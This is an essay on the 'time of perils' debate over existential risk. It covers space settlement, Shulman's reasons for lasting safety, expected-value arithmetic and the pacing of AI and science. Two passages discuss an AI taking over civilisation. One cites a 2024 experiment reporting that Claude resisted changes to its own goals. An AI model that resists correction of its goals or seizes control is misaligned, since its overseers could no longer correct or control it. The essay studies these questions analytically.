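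Matthew Rendall answered him in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024). He agrees that many settlements would stay vulnerable but doubts that all of them would. He expects some groups to leave Earth to get away from its civilisation, perhaps explicitly to preserve humanity. They could refuse all contact, so that no hostile AI or harmful ideology could reach them as information. Others might give up modern technology. Only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a very long future. He also thinks that distance would help defenders, who could see an attack coming from far away, and that few attackers would have reason to cross the solar system to destroy isolated settlements.

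Some readers of the post were not convinced. One pointed out that a hostile AI could send a killer probe much more easily than people could send a colony, and that present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in only about ten years. Another thought settlements would need technology at least as good as ours to survive, which makes it hard to see how a colony could give up modern life. A third argued that every new colony would be another place where somebody might invent something that could destroy all the others.

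The disagreement is about how many disasters could strike every settlement at once. Suppose ten settlements each have a 20% chance of being destroyed in a given century. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in ten million. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys them all, the total risk is about 1%, and building another ninety settlements would hardly change it. Ord believes the danger from unaligned AI is almost completely correlated across planets, and he puts it at 10% this century. On his figures, space settlement would leave most of the present risk in place unless Rendall's hermits could hide from an AI that had defeated everyone else.

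The case for space settlement is stronger for pandemics. A voyage to Mars takes more than half a year with present methods, longer than most infections last, so an outbreak on Earth would probably not spread there by accident. Carrying a pathogen there on purpose would be very hard for the lone attackers in Righetti's model, but much easier for a government with a space programme. Once settlers could live without supplies from Earth, settlement might therefore reduce the chance that small-scale misuse ends in extinction, but it would not protect people on the planet that was attacked.

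### Shulman's list

In 2022, Shulman gave seven reasons for thinking it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. One is his forecast that cheap defences will make civilisation immune to pathogens. The table lists all seven from *Time of perils*, with an obvious limit to each.

| What Shulman expects | What it would protect against | Limit |
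|---|---|---|
| Riches and technology that make people immune to natural disasters | Asteroids, volcanoes, natural plagues | These are already a very small part of the risk |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | Natural and engineered pandemics | People must install and maintain them everywhere |
| Neutral countries that can withstand a nuclear winter | Extinction after a nuclear war | The war could still kill billions |
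| Small, local supply chains that regrow after disruption | A collapse with no recovery | Small groups might also make weapons locally |
| Settlements in space | Disasters confined to one place | Some disasters could reach every settlement |
| Aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI and many other threats | Hostile AI and much else | Someone has to build it, and it has to stay aligned |
| Stable policies, such as AI police that enforce arms treaties for billions of years | War with weapons of mass destruction | A bad policy might become just as permanent |

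"Aligned" AI here means AI whose goals fit human wellbeing. Shulman offers these as reasons that work together, so an objection to one does not defeat the rest. Several are modest extensions of things people already do. For instance, countries could stockpile food against a nuclear winter without any great advance in wisdom or science.

But the first five reasons would not lower the risk enough on the estimates that pessimists use. If everything on Ord's list disappeared except unaligned AI and unforeseen human-made dangers, the risk this century would still be about 13%. Only Shulman's last two reasons deal directly with hostile AI, offer protection against inventions that nobody has made yet, and explain why a low risk should stay low. So the case for a lasting fall depends mostly on AI.

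### An AI that ends the danger

Thorstad mentions in a footnote the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by, for example, putting civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. He sets it aside because it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to settle in one paper.

Commenters on Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum mainly discussed this omission. One reader called it very unsatisfactory because, as far as he could see, AI with human-level general abilities is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another defended Thorstad, arguing that the academic literature mostly makes the other three arguments and that the idea of an all-powerful AI solving everything for ever is "severely unproven". By the end of the exchange, he agreed that the AI argument deserved more than a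 footnote. Both had a point. Thorstad's mathematics does not depend on AI, but in questioning the time-of-perils hypothesis he leaves out the argument that matters most to many of the people who accept it.

In a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall argues that AI might lower existential risk for good. He treats superintelligence as a transition risk, which may never arise because superintelligence may be impossible. If a benign superintelligence became more powerful than all its rivals, it might permanently neutralise the other existential risks, which is what Thorstad's argument requires. Rendall thinks it reasonable to assign a probability of 5% or 10% to something, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, securing humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he replied that it was only his subjective judgement, though he felt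 fairly sure that 0.5% was too low.

Growiec and Prettner give some support to the idea that one AI would end up in charge. Unlike a person, software can copy itself perfectly and run on all the available hardware, so small differences in ability between rival systems could grow until one of them dominated. They regard this concentration of power as an unappealing feature of an AI takeover, but the argument from AI depends on something very similar.

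In their breakdown of the possible outcomes, the good one requires four steps. AI able to do all economically valuable work must arrive, take over the important decisions, start with goals that fit human wellbeing, and be able to correct those goals later. If each step has an even chance, the good outcome has a probability of 6%, and a takeover that ends in disaster has a probability of 19%. In the remaining 75% of cases, the AI never arrives or never takes over, and humanity has to deal with the other dangers some other way. If a takeover is 80% likely and each of the last two steps has only a one in ten chance of failure, the good outcome rises to 65% and disaster falls to 15%. They invented these numbers to illustrate a wide range of opinions, and nobody has asked experts to estimate the steps separately.

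AI could also make people much safer without taking over. It might find new vaccines, check software for flaws or help inspectors verify a treaty. This seems more likely than a benevolent takeover, but it would leave people in charge, with their rivalries. It is harder to see how AI's help alone could guarantee a low risk for ten thousand years.

Shulman imagines AI police that enforce treaties for billions of years. Growiec and Prettner do not mention him, but they discuss a problem that his idea raises. They consider an AI dangerous if nobody can change its goals, because people will learn things about the world and about themselves that no one foresaw when they set those goals. But an AI with nearly any goal has a reason to resist changes to it, since a changed AI would no longer pursue it. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers observed such resistance in Anthropic's Claude.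 So a system stable enough to keep the risk low forever might also be too rigid to correct its own mistakes.

One answer is to make only a few narrow rules permanent, such as a ban on weapons that could kill everybody, and leave the rest open to revision. A narrow rule is less likely to turn out badly, but it covers fewer dangers, so people would eventually have to add more rules, and they would need a way to do so that a tyrant could not use to add his own. Nobody has shown how to build an AI that would keep such a rule for a century, let alone for longer than our species has existed.

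Growiec and Prettner's four steps can be made to give almost any answer, and Rethink Priorities' more detailed version could fail at 18 points. The argument from AI is still the only one of the four arguments that could plausibly cut the risk from all causes by a factor of hundreds within a century or two, though Ord also ranks AI as the greatest danger.

### What would make misuse rarer

A lasting fall in the risk from misuse is a narrower claim than a lasting fall in all existential risk. Growing wealth would help governments pay for defences, but it would also help attackers. Righetti's estimate begins with the number of people who can afford the equipment, which rises as the world gets richer and the equipment gets cheaper. If incomes doubled and nothing else changed, many more people would be able to attempt an attack.

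The effect of aligned AI depends on whose wishes it follows. Growiec and Prettner define alignment as a fit between an AI's goals and the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that does what its user asks is aligned in a narrower sense, and it would also do what a terrorist asked. It would reduce misuse only if it refused such requests, or if defenders had better systems than attackers.

Shulman's detection, barriers and sterilisation have neither weakness. A building with clean air protects the people in it no matter who released the virus, and it doesn't depend on a wise government, a Martian colony or an obedient superintelligence. Such buildings could be ready long before any of those, since the technology largely exists and the obstacles are cost and upkeep. A country that paid for these defences could protect its people much sooner than the few centuries Shulman allows. Cyberattacks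 have no equally simple remedy, because new software can bring new flaws.

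## Is a small chance of a lasting fall enough?

Even someone who finds all these reasons weak may give them some weight, and a little could be enough. If existential risk did fall for good, the future would be so long that even a modest chance of this might justify a great deal of prevention now. Thorstad concedes this in principle. In the online discussion of the first version of his paper, he wrote that a one in a million chance of a strong enough fall would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. He and his critics disagree about what probability to assign to such a fall, and about how much to subtract from the estimated value for other reasons.

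### Averaging over what might come later

You find the expected value of an uncertain future by multiplying the value of each possibility by your credence in it (your degree of belief, as a probability) and adding up the results.

Suppose that the perilous period lasts only for this century and carries a 20% risk. You have a 5% credence that the residual risk will be 0.01% a century, and a 95% credence that the risk will stay at 20%. In the safe case, the future after this century is worth 9,999*v*, where *v* is again the value of one century. In the dangerous case it is worth 4*v*. The average is 0.05 × 9,999*v* + 0.95 × 4*v*, or about 500*v*. (Counted from today, with a 20% chance of not getting through this century, the whole future is worth about 400*v*.)

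As in the simple model, a 10% cut in this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of having this century and everything after it. Here that is worth about 0.02 × 505*v*, or 10*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if there were no chance of a fall. So 99% of the value comes from a lasting fall in risk that you think is only 5% likely.

Averaging the risks instead of the values would hide this. The average residual risk is about 19% a century, and a future with a constant 19% risk is worth only 4.3*v*.

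The table shows what happens at other credences, and with a much lower residual risk in the safe case:

| Credence in the safe case | Value of a 10% cut if the safe risk is 0.01% a century | If it is one in a million a century |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100v | 10,000v |
| 5% | 10v | 1,000v |
| 1% | 2.1v | 200v |
| 0.1% | 0.3v | 20v |
| One in a million | 0.1002v | 0.12v |
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the residual risk is 0.01%, a one-in-a-million credence in a lasting fall adds almost nothing to the value of the cut. The credence must reach about one in 2,000 to double that value.

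Thorstad's concession holds if later centuries are worth much more than this one. If value grew with the cube of time, a safe future with a 0.01% risk per century would be worth about 6 × 10^16 *v*. A one in a million credence in that future would then make the 10% cut worth over a billion *v*.

Someone with no idea what the residual risk will be might spread their credence evenly from zero to 20%. The expected length of humanity's future is then infinite, because the probability they give to humanity surviving *t* centuries falls only in proportion to 1/*t*. But the expected value adds up so slowly that the first billion years contribute only about 74*v*, so the 10% cut is worth about 1.5*v* over that period. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also doubts that people could bring about infinite value, since they can only reach a finite region of space.

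### Weitzman's lowest rate

The same arithmetic appears in climate policy, where economists use a discount rate to reduce the value of a benefit the longer people must wait for it. A constant risk of extinction works like a discount rate, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked what to do when nobody knows the right rate.

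Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. A dollar that arrives in 200 years is worth 13.5 cents today at 1% and less than a hundredth of a cent at 5%. The average is 6.8 cents, which is what a single rate of 1.35% would give. At 3%, the average of the two rates, the dollar would be worth only a quarter of a cent. Weitzman proved that the correct single rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the wait gets longer, because compounding makes the value at higher rates negligible by comparison.

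Our example behaves the same way. A survivor should expect a risk of about 19% in the first century after the perilous period, 13% after ten more centuries, 3.6% after twenty and 0.015% after fifty. (The expected hazard inside a misuse window also falls with survival, but a window of a few years gives this effect much less time to work.)

Weitzman also considered a near future with a known discount rate, followed by a distant future with an uncertain one. Uncertainty about the distant rate doesn't reduce the discounting over the near future, which here is the perilous period. If that period lasted twenty centuries instead of one, the 10% cut would be worth only about 0.24*v*, even with the same 5% credence in the safe case.

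Economists have disputed Weitzman's result for money, because if you compare investments by their final value rather than their present value, the highest rate comes to dominate instead of the lowest. That dispute doesn't affect the argument about survival, because the chance that anyone will be alive in a distant century is the average of the chances in each case.

### High now and low later

Averaging this century's risk and later risk separately can give the wrong value for reducing risk. Suppose you think the world is equally likely to be safe, with a risk of 0.01% in every century including this one, or dangerous, with a risk of 20% in every century. Your average risk for this century is 10%, and the average value of the future if humanity survives this century is about 5,000*v*. Multiplying these averages wrongly suggests that a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50*v*.

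In fact it is worth 0.1*v*, because the safe world has very little risk to reduce and the dangerous world is unlikely to have a long future even if this risk is prevented. A commenter in the discussion of Thorstad's paper warned against this mistake of valuing prevention by combining the danger of one world with the long future of another.

So the credence that matters is in risk being both high now and low later. Someone could be 50% confident that humanity will last for millions of years and still have very little confidence in that combination.

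### How unlikely is a rise and then a permanent fall?

On the time-of-perils hypothesis, existential risk was moderate for a while, recently rose and is still rising, but will soon drop to an almost unnoticeable level and stay there forever. Thorstad thinks this pattern should seem very improbable unless we have a specific reason to expect it, because few quantities in nature behave this way. Without such a reason, he wrote, most people would give it a probability below one in a million, or perhaps one in a billion. A higher figure therefore needs an argument, and he finds the arguments that don't involve AI too weak.

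One commenter replied that the other possibilities are strange too. If risk is high this century, as the pessimists in this debate believe, there are three simple possibilities: it was always high, it became high recently and will stay high, or it is high only now.

Humanity's past is strong evidence against the first path. At a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving the 6,000 years of civilisation would be about one in 650,000, and the chance of surviving the 300,000 years of our species would be about one in 10^291. Anyone who asks the question will find that humanity has survived, because only survivors can look back. But if the risk had been that high, they should also find many close calls in the record, and the commenter saw few before 1900.

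That leaves a permanent rise and a temporary one. The commenter saw no reason to think the permanent rise much more likely, and wanted strong arguments before putting the temporary one below 10%. He pointed out that when a person's risk of death jumps from one in 10,000 to one in five, it seldom stays there. Someone who is shot at or catches a dangerous infection usually either dies or returns to roughly their old level of risk. He accepted that such examples give no reason to expect risk to end up far *below* its old level.

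Another participant objected that a temporary rise is not enough, because it must also be short and be followed by very low risk. Risk could follow many other paths, such as swinging up and down, wandering at random or making rare sudden jumps, and most of them leave it high on average. The first commenter agreed that he had overlooked the swings. He thought priors alone might justify odds of between 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 against the hypothesis, but nothing like a million to one.

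This narrows the dispute a great deal. In the one-century example, a 10% credence in a lasting fall makes the 10% cut worth 20*v*, almost all of it from the possibility of that fall. With a credence of 0.1%, the same possibility only raises the cut's value from 0.1*v* to 0.3*v*.

Listing possible paths can't settle how likely a lasting fall is, because the answer depends on how finely one divides them. Thorstad's prior is lower partly because he compares one very specific path with all the others. But he is right that the exact path matters. Suppose that in the safe case, risk returned to 20% for one century in every hundred. The 10% cut would then be worth about 0.6*v* instead of 10*v*.

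### Few causes or many

A better prior would start from what causes the risk. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) compares two possibilities. If most of the risk comes from a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, then surviving another thousand centuries would be compelling evidence that people had neutralised them. Risk would therefore have to fall for any civilisation that lasted that long, however dangerous the present was. But if there is no practical limit to how many technologies people can invent, each new one might bring its own independent danger, as in Bostrom's urn of inventions.

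People judge the same claim very differently depending on which of the two pictures they use. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If he is right, and the risk this century is 20%, cutting that risk by a tenth is worth at least 2,500*v*. Sittler replies that lasting a billion years means surviving each of ten million centuries, and that giving this a tiny probability no longer looks overconfident.

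Beckstead's 1% is reasonable if the centuries share their dangers, because getting through the early ones then makes the later ones safer. It is far too high if each century brings independent dangers. Inventions might also run out once people reach what Sittler calls "technological maturity", having developed and survived every possible major technology. But if reaching it meant surviving 500 independent technologies with a 1% risk each, the chance of getting there would be under 1%.

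### Eighteen premises and twenty scenarios

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a Rethink Priorities report, instead approaches the credence by listing what would have to be true. It covers the version of the hypothesis in which AI that does what people want ends the danger. Six of its 18 premises concern the present risk, five concern whether such an AI could remove that risk and keep it low, five concern whether the resulting future would be large and good, and two concern the moral theory used to add up that future's value.

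Bernard gives no probabilities of his own, but he illustrates how they multiply. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.00038% chance of holding. At 75% each, the chance would be 0.56%. By the same calculation, 95% each would give 40%.

He warns against taking these numbers seriously. Splitting almost any claim into enough stages and giving each a middling probability will make the claim look absurd. Some of his premises are also correlated. An AI capable of stopping engineered pandemics would probably be better at stopping a hostile AI. And if somebody builds the AI, a credence about later risk needs only the five premises about that risk. At 50% each they give about 3%, and at 75% each about 24%. That is much closer to the commenter's range than to Thorstad's prior.

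A companion study, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, builds numerical models of 20 scenarios by combining four paths for risk with five for the value of each year. Risk can stay constant, fall once after a time of perils, fall gradually, or rise again in a second dangerous period, which he calls a second "great filter". Value can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or rise quickly to a ceiling. He also varies how long a reduction in risk lasts.

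These are some of his results for an action that lowers the yearly risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The units are years of a world like today's:

| Path of risk | If value is constant | If value grows cubically |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 55,000 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 44,000 |
| Gradual fall | 0.0005 | 0.56 |

With constant value, the time of perils makes the action about 18 times as valuable, or worth about three days of today's world. With cubic growth, it makes the action about 160,000 times as valuable. A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth. Expecting one or two more dangerous periods after this one therefore doesn't change the estimate much, but expecting an endless series of them would change it a lot.

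Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* concludes in its summary of the models that a minuscule credence in one scenario "won't overshadow the collective view", because all 20 scenarios have finite value. This is too reassuring, since a finite value can still be large enough to dominate an average. In the table, a one in a million credence in a time of perils with cubic growth would contribute about 0.05 years, a hundred times the value of the action in the least favourable scenario.

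Bernard concludes more cautiously that anyone who wants to justify work on existential risk by the AI version of the hypothesis alone must be comfortable basing decisions on probabilities below 1%. He does not argue that such work is a poor use of money, and he notes other arguments for it, including versions of the hypothesis without AI and the common-sense case for protecting people alive now.

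### Is it fanatical to let long shots decide?

Many people think a theory has gone wrong if it ranks a tiny chance of an enormous benefit above a large benefit that is certain. Suppose you can either save a million lives for sure or take a one in a trillion chance of making 10^30 good lives possible. The gamble has the higher expected value by a factor of a trillion. Philosophers call a theory that always recommends such gambles *fanatical*. Thorstad mentions the worry in a footnote, and Bernard thinks some defenders of existential risk work may need a fanatical theory.

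One reply is that a 5% or even 1% chance is not tiny. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. If your credence in a lasting fall is in the range the forum commenter defended, you can take that chance seriously without having an unusual attitude to risk.

However, the chance that a particular project secures a long future is much smaller. If a project removes a ten-thousandth of a 20% risk, and there is a 5% chance that a long future follows, the project's chance of securing one is about one in a million.

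The chance is small partly because any single project is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, which isn't a problem when there are many projects. A voter has only a small chance of deciding an election, but millions of voters together do decide it, and thousands of projects might together prevent a catastrophe. But adding more projects doesn't raise the 5% chance that risk will fall for good. That chance concerns a single fact about the world, so if risk won't fall for good, none of the projects will secure a long future.

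Those who accept fanaticism usually defend it with a chain of trades. You begin with a certain gain, and each trade gives up 1% of your current chance of winning for a prize ten times as large. Each trade seems good, but after 2,000 of them your chance is about one in 500 million. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must also accept something strange, which is turning down one of the trades along the way even though it looks as good as the one before. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million, for example, must turn down the trade that crosses that threshold.

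Thorstad prefers to combine several objections rather than rely on rejecting fanaticism. He thinks a single objection, such as aversion to risk, would have to be implausibly strong to cancel an advantage of 10^15. Someone who begins with that advantage and gives the time of perils a credence of one in 100,000 is left with 10^10. Doubts about their moral theory might reduce this by another factor of ten, and so might the possibility that the future will be bad. He says the case might survive all this, but with a much smaller advantage left to withstand further objections.

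The charge of fanaticism doesn't seem to me a decisive objection, but it does seem a good reason to distrust very large results. It has little force when the credence in a lasting fall is 1% or more. Below about one in a million, the whole case depends on whether the credence is, say, one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody has evidence that could tell those apart.

### Being sure of the window

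Someone can be very confident that AI misuse will be most dangerous for a limited time without having a settled view on whether total risk will fall lastingly. The misuse window lasts years or decades, and people can soon check much of the claim about it by direct measurement. A lasting fall in total risk has to cover every kind of danger for tens of thousands of years.

Bernard's premises require far more than a misuse window that closes. One is that no terrorist or tyrant ever gains control of an AI that does what its user wants. Another is that other dangers do not destroy humanity before the helpful AI arrives. His example is biological attack pulling far ahead of defence, so a severe enough misuse window would make a safe future less likely. The present danger must also be existential, which most misuse would not be.

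Even seeing the window close would be only weak evidence that total existential risk had fallen for good. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the window will close by 2040 and a 5% chance that total existential risk will fall for good by then. A lasting fall in total risk requires the window to close, so seeing it close should raise your estimate of the chance of a lasting fall from 5% to only about 5.6%.

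The programme discussed earlier removes a tenth of a 1% extinction risk over a ten-year window. If the risk afterwards will be either 0.01% or 20% a century, someone with a 10% credence in the lower figure should value the programme at about 1*v*. Someone with a 0.1% credence should value it at about 0.014*v*, roughly a seventieth as much.

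## Is it better to shorten the window, lower the risk within it, or postpone it?

People can close a misuse window sooner, make each year of it safer, or postpone it. What follows the window affects how much it matters for the far future, but mostly doesn't affect how these options compare. One example is a ten-year window with a yearly hazard of 1.5%, the median expert's figure in the 2025 survey for a very deadly epidemic if AI matches the best virologists.

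| What changes | Window | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years at 1.5% | 14.0% |
| It closes two years early | 8 years at 1.5% | 11.4% |
| The yearly hazard halves | 10 years at 0.75% | 7.3% |
| It opens and closes two years late | 10 years at 1.5% | 14.0% |
| It opens two years late but closes on time | 8 years at 1.5% | 11.4% |

Halving the hazard lowers the total risk more than closing the window two years early, mainly because it is a larger proportional cut. Cutting the hazard by a fifth, to 1.2%, would give the same 11.4% total risk as closing the window two years early, and closing it five years early would give the same 7.3% as halving the hazard. The choice therefore depends on which cut is easier to achieve. The experts in the survey thought two safeguards could remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds, which makes halving the hazard look achievable. Closing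 the biological window two years early would require speeding up the whole chain from detection to vaccination.

Lowering the hazard also works when nobody knows how long the window will last. If the window lasted thirty years, the total risk would be 36.5%. Halving the hazard would cut that to 20.2%, while closing the window two years early would cut it only to 34.5%.

The comparison changes if some years are more dangerous than others. Suppose the hazard starts at 3% and falls steadily to zero over the ten years as defences arrive. Cutting off the last two years removes the safest ones, so the total risk falls only from 13.9% to 13.4%. If the window instead opened two years late and the defences still arrived on the original schedule, it would skip the two most dangerous years and the total would be 9.2%.

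Postponing the window helps only if the defences are not delayed too. In the two-date model, the window's length is the defence time minus the diffusion lag. Keeping a finished model among vetted users lengthens the lag, and defenders can use the model in the meantime, as Mozilla did. If a company instead delays training the model, defenders can still stockpile masks, pass screening laws and replace old machines, but they can't look for the flaws that only the new model would find. Delaying release will therefore usually help defenders more than delaying training by the same amount of time.

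### The argument for speed

Some economists think faster economic growth is the safest course. Aschenbrenner argued in his original paper that faster growth during the time of perils raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. He added that even a short stagnation "could substantially curtail the future of humanity."

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple version of the argument. They assume that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and that civilisation passes through each level of technology once. The summed hazard is then the hazard at each level times the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress lowers this sum because it shortens the time at every level without changing the hazard there. If the ten-year window consists of ten one-year stages, progress that is 25% faster gets through them in eight years, and the total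 risk falls from 14.0% to 11.4%.

Speeding up may look like a mistake while it happens, because a society reaches the more dangerous levels sooner. Its hazard may rise for some years, and people at the time see only the rise. In the paper's simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward from today raises the chance of lasting survival, which is about 65%, by roughly 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the leap skips only ten years, each with a risk of about 0.1%.

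Stopping at a dangerous level is much worse in this model, because society then faces that level's hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again, and if this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would end in catastrophe.

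A similar point applies to pausing AI development once the window is open. If the weights of a dangerous model are already public, attackers still have it during the pause, so the hazard continues until someone deploys defences that don't require better AI.

The argument for speed requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, but going faster can make it come sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a world that stopped at a low level of technology with a tiny hazard might last far longer on average than one that hurried towards a permanently higher hazard.

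They also assume that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. If safety measures improve on a separate schedule, speeding up only the technology can reduce the chance of lasting survival to zero. When they add policy to the version of the model in which people become willing to pay for safety as they grow richer, they assume that governments respond sensibly. They think slowing technology would lower total risk only if policy failed badly and for a long time. They say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because much of the benefit of speed comes from reaching strict regulation sooner.

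I think AI doesn't currently meet the condition that everything speeds up together. AI has made exploits much quicker to write, while companies have become slower to install patches. AI has so far done little to speed up DNA-screening laws or the replacement of old hospital equipment. Until that changes, faster AI progress will probably bring the window's opening forward by more than its closing.

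### Racing to safety

Clancy asks the same question about science in general, and his answer depends on whether scientific progress moves the start of the dangerous period, its end, or both. In his main model, the period begins when science makes new kinds of biological attack possible, and it ends only when something like transformative AI changes the world completely. An extra year of science therefore starts the period a year earlier without changing when it ends. This would lengthen the ten-year window to eleven years and raise its total risk to 15.3%.

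In a later part of his report, "Racing to Safety", he considers the possibility that ordinary science ends the danger by finding defences. Say the window would open in ten years and close in twenty. If science ran 25% faster throughout, the window would open in eight years and close in sixteen, so it would last eight years instead of ten. The extra speed shortens the window only if it continues while the window is open. A one-time gain of one year before the window opened would make both dates a year earlier, and the window would still last ten years.

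His evidence is that research follows threats. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divided its spending among 107 disease categories roughly in line with the deaths each caused, although no official rule required this. NIH institutes' budgets mostly grew in step between 1980 and 2010, with the large exception of the institute for allergy and infectious diseases, whose budget jumped in the 1980s in response to AIDS and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. In 2020 researchers began more clinical trials for COVID-19 than would be expected from the pattern for other diseases, even given its very large potential death toll, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May of that year were about it.

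The forecasting tournament gives similar evidence. Clancy estimated the yearly chance that participants gave to an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity, assuming that transformative AI did not arrive and nothing else wiped out humanity. The biosecurity experts' rate was 0.41% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.13% afterwards, but the superforecasters' rate hardly fell. Clancy notes that nobody knows how much of the decline the forecasters credited to science.

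This is good evidence that funding and researchers respond quickly once a threat is obvious. It is weaker evidence that they respond beforehand, since only the bioterrorism funding came before the deaths, and weaker still that their work succeeds in time. Effective combination treatment for HIV came into use in 1996, fifteen years after doctors first described AIDS. With the same delay, a solution to AI misuse would come after a ten-year window had closed or the damage had been done.

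Faster science that brings forward only the start of the dangerous period makes that period longer, but it can still be worthwhile if it also makes each dangerous year safer. Clancy calculates that a programme that speeds up science by a year would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to break even on extinction. He estimates that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality risk by about 0.26%. The 2% reflects his assumption that the dangerous period has about a 2% chance of ending each year, so it lasts fifty years on average and one more year makes it 2% longer. A shorter period would require a larger cut, such as 9% if an eleventh year were added to a ten-year period.

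He also raises the possibility that the biological discoveries attackers would need already exist, and that only a lack of skill in using them keeps the danger down. AI may soon supply that skill. If the experts are right about the size of the danger, he thinks the chance of this is about 50%. In that case, faster biology can't open the window any sooner and may help to close it, while faster AI can open it sooner as well as help to close it. Someone could then want medical research to speed up and frontier AI to slow down without contradiction.

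Overall, Clancy thinks there is about a 6% chance that we live in a world where faster science is not worth the added risk of extinction. He doesn't calculate an expected value from this, because the losses in that 6% might be large enough to determine the result, and he distrusts extrapolating so far beyond experience with models. He would rather pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

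### When the danger comes from the change itself

All of this treats misuse as a state risk. For a transition risk, speed has a different effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model it by letting the yearly hazard grow with the pace of progress raised to some power. Doubling the pace halves the time a given advance takes, so the total depends on that power:

| Power | Yearly hazard at double the pace | Total risk from the same advance (small risks) |
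|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Falls by about 29% |
| 1 | Twice as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubles |

A power of 1 applies when each experiment carries the same risk whether people run them together or one after another. The power is higher if running many at once makes each more dangerous, and lower if one safety measure can cover them all. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, protects against ten risky experiments as well as against one, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety cabinets.

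Real technology carries both kinds of risk, so the safest speed is somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate "remains positive" as long as there is "any state risk at all," in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). In the abstract of the newer version of their paper, they write that this rate "may easily be high."

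The five AI generations from the two-date model show how this might work for misuse. Each opened a window of 13 months. If the generations arrive six months apart, the windows overlap and at least one is open for 37 months. If they arrive 13 months apart, the danger lasts 65 months. So if one open window is about as dangerous as three, the faster schedule is safer. If every open window adds its own danger, the schedule makes no difference, because the windows total 65 months either way. And if the same engineers and officials have to deal with each generation in turn, as is probably the case at a water company or a health ministry, a rush of new models makes them slower on every one, and the slower schedule is safer.

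The usual advice about state risks is to get through them quickly. For misuse, that means speeding up defence, because defence ends the state.

The risk from a powerful AI with goals of its own is closer to a pure transition risk, so waiting makes more sense for it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on AI alignment would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, it's worth waiting as long as all other existential risks together stay below about 1% a year. Ord's figures for everything except unaligned AI add up to less than 0.1% a year.

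McAleese assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would end nearly every other danger, so delaying it would keep a misuse window open longer if nothing else closed it. But he also assumes that a year of alignment research lowers the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, so misuse would need a yearly extinction risk near 1% to justify hurrying. Clancy estimates that the biosecurity experts' forecasts imply only about 0.023% a year from engineered pathogens during the dangerous period. The one percentage point is a guess, though, and if a year of research lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a point, McAleese's rule would favour hurrying.

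### Speeding up the right things

Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. McAleese recommends it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may protect better against pandemics than changing the pace of all research. If this approach made the example window open two years later and close two years earlier, the window would last six years and carry a risk of 8.7%.

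In a 1955 essay that Clancy discusses, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them. He thought military science stayed secret for perhaps five years, and that any separation would break down within ten. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is close. Five years would be half of our example window.

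AI seems to support von Neumann's objection, since a model that finds software flaws for Mozilla can also find them for a criminal. Developers can still separate the two kinds of user for a while by giving the model to defenders first. Some protective technologies, such as air filters, also have little harmful use. Subsidising clean indoor air or the rewriting of old software in safer languages therefore avoids the objection, though it doesn't postpone the start of the window.

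### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to help develop the means to slow down, but they didn't ask for a slowdown, and they disagreed about what those means should be. On 12 September, Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him the same day.

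*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) summarises Amodei's hope that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. This work mainly protects against AI that escapes control. Some of it also helps prevent misuse, since testing can show whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but it doesn't install patches or shorten the time it takes to make a vaccine.

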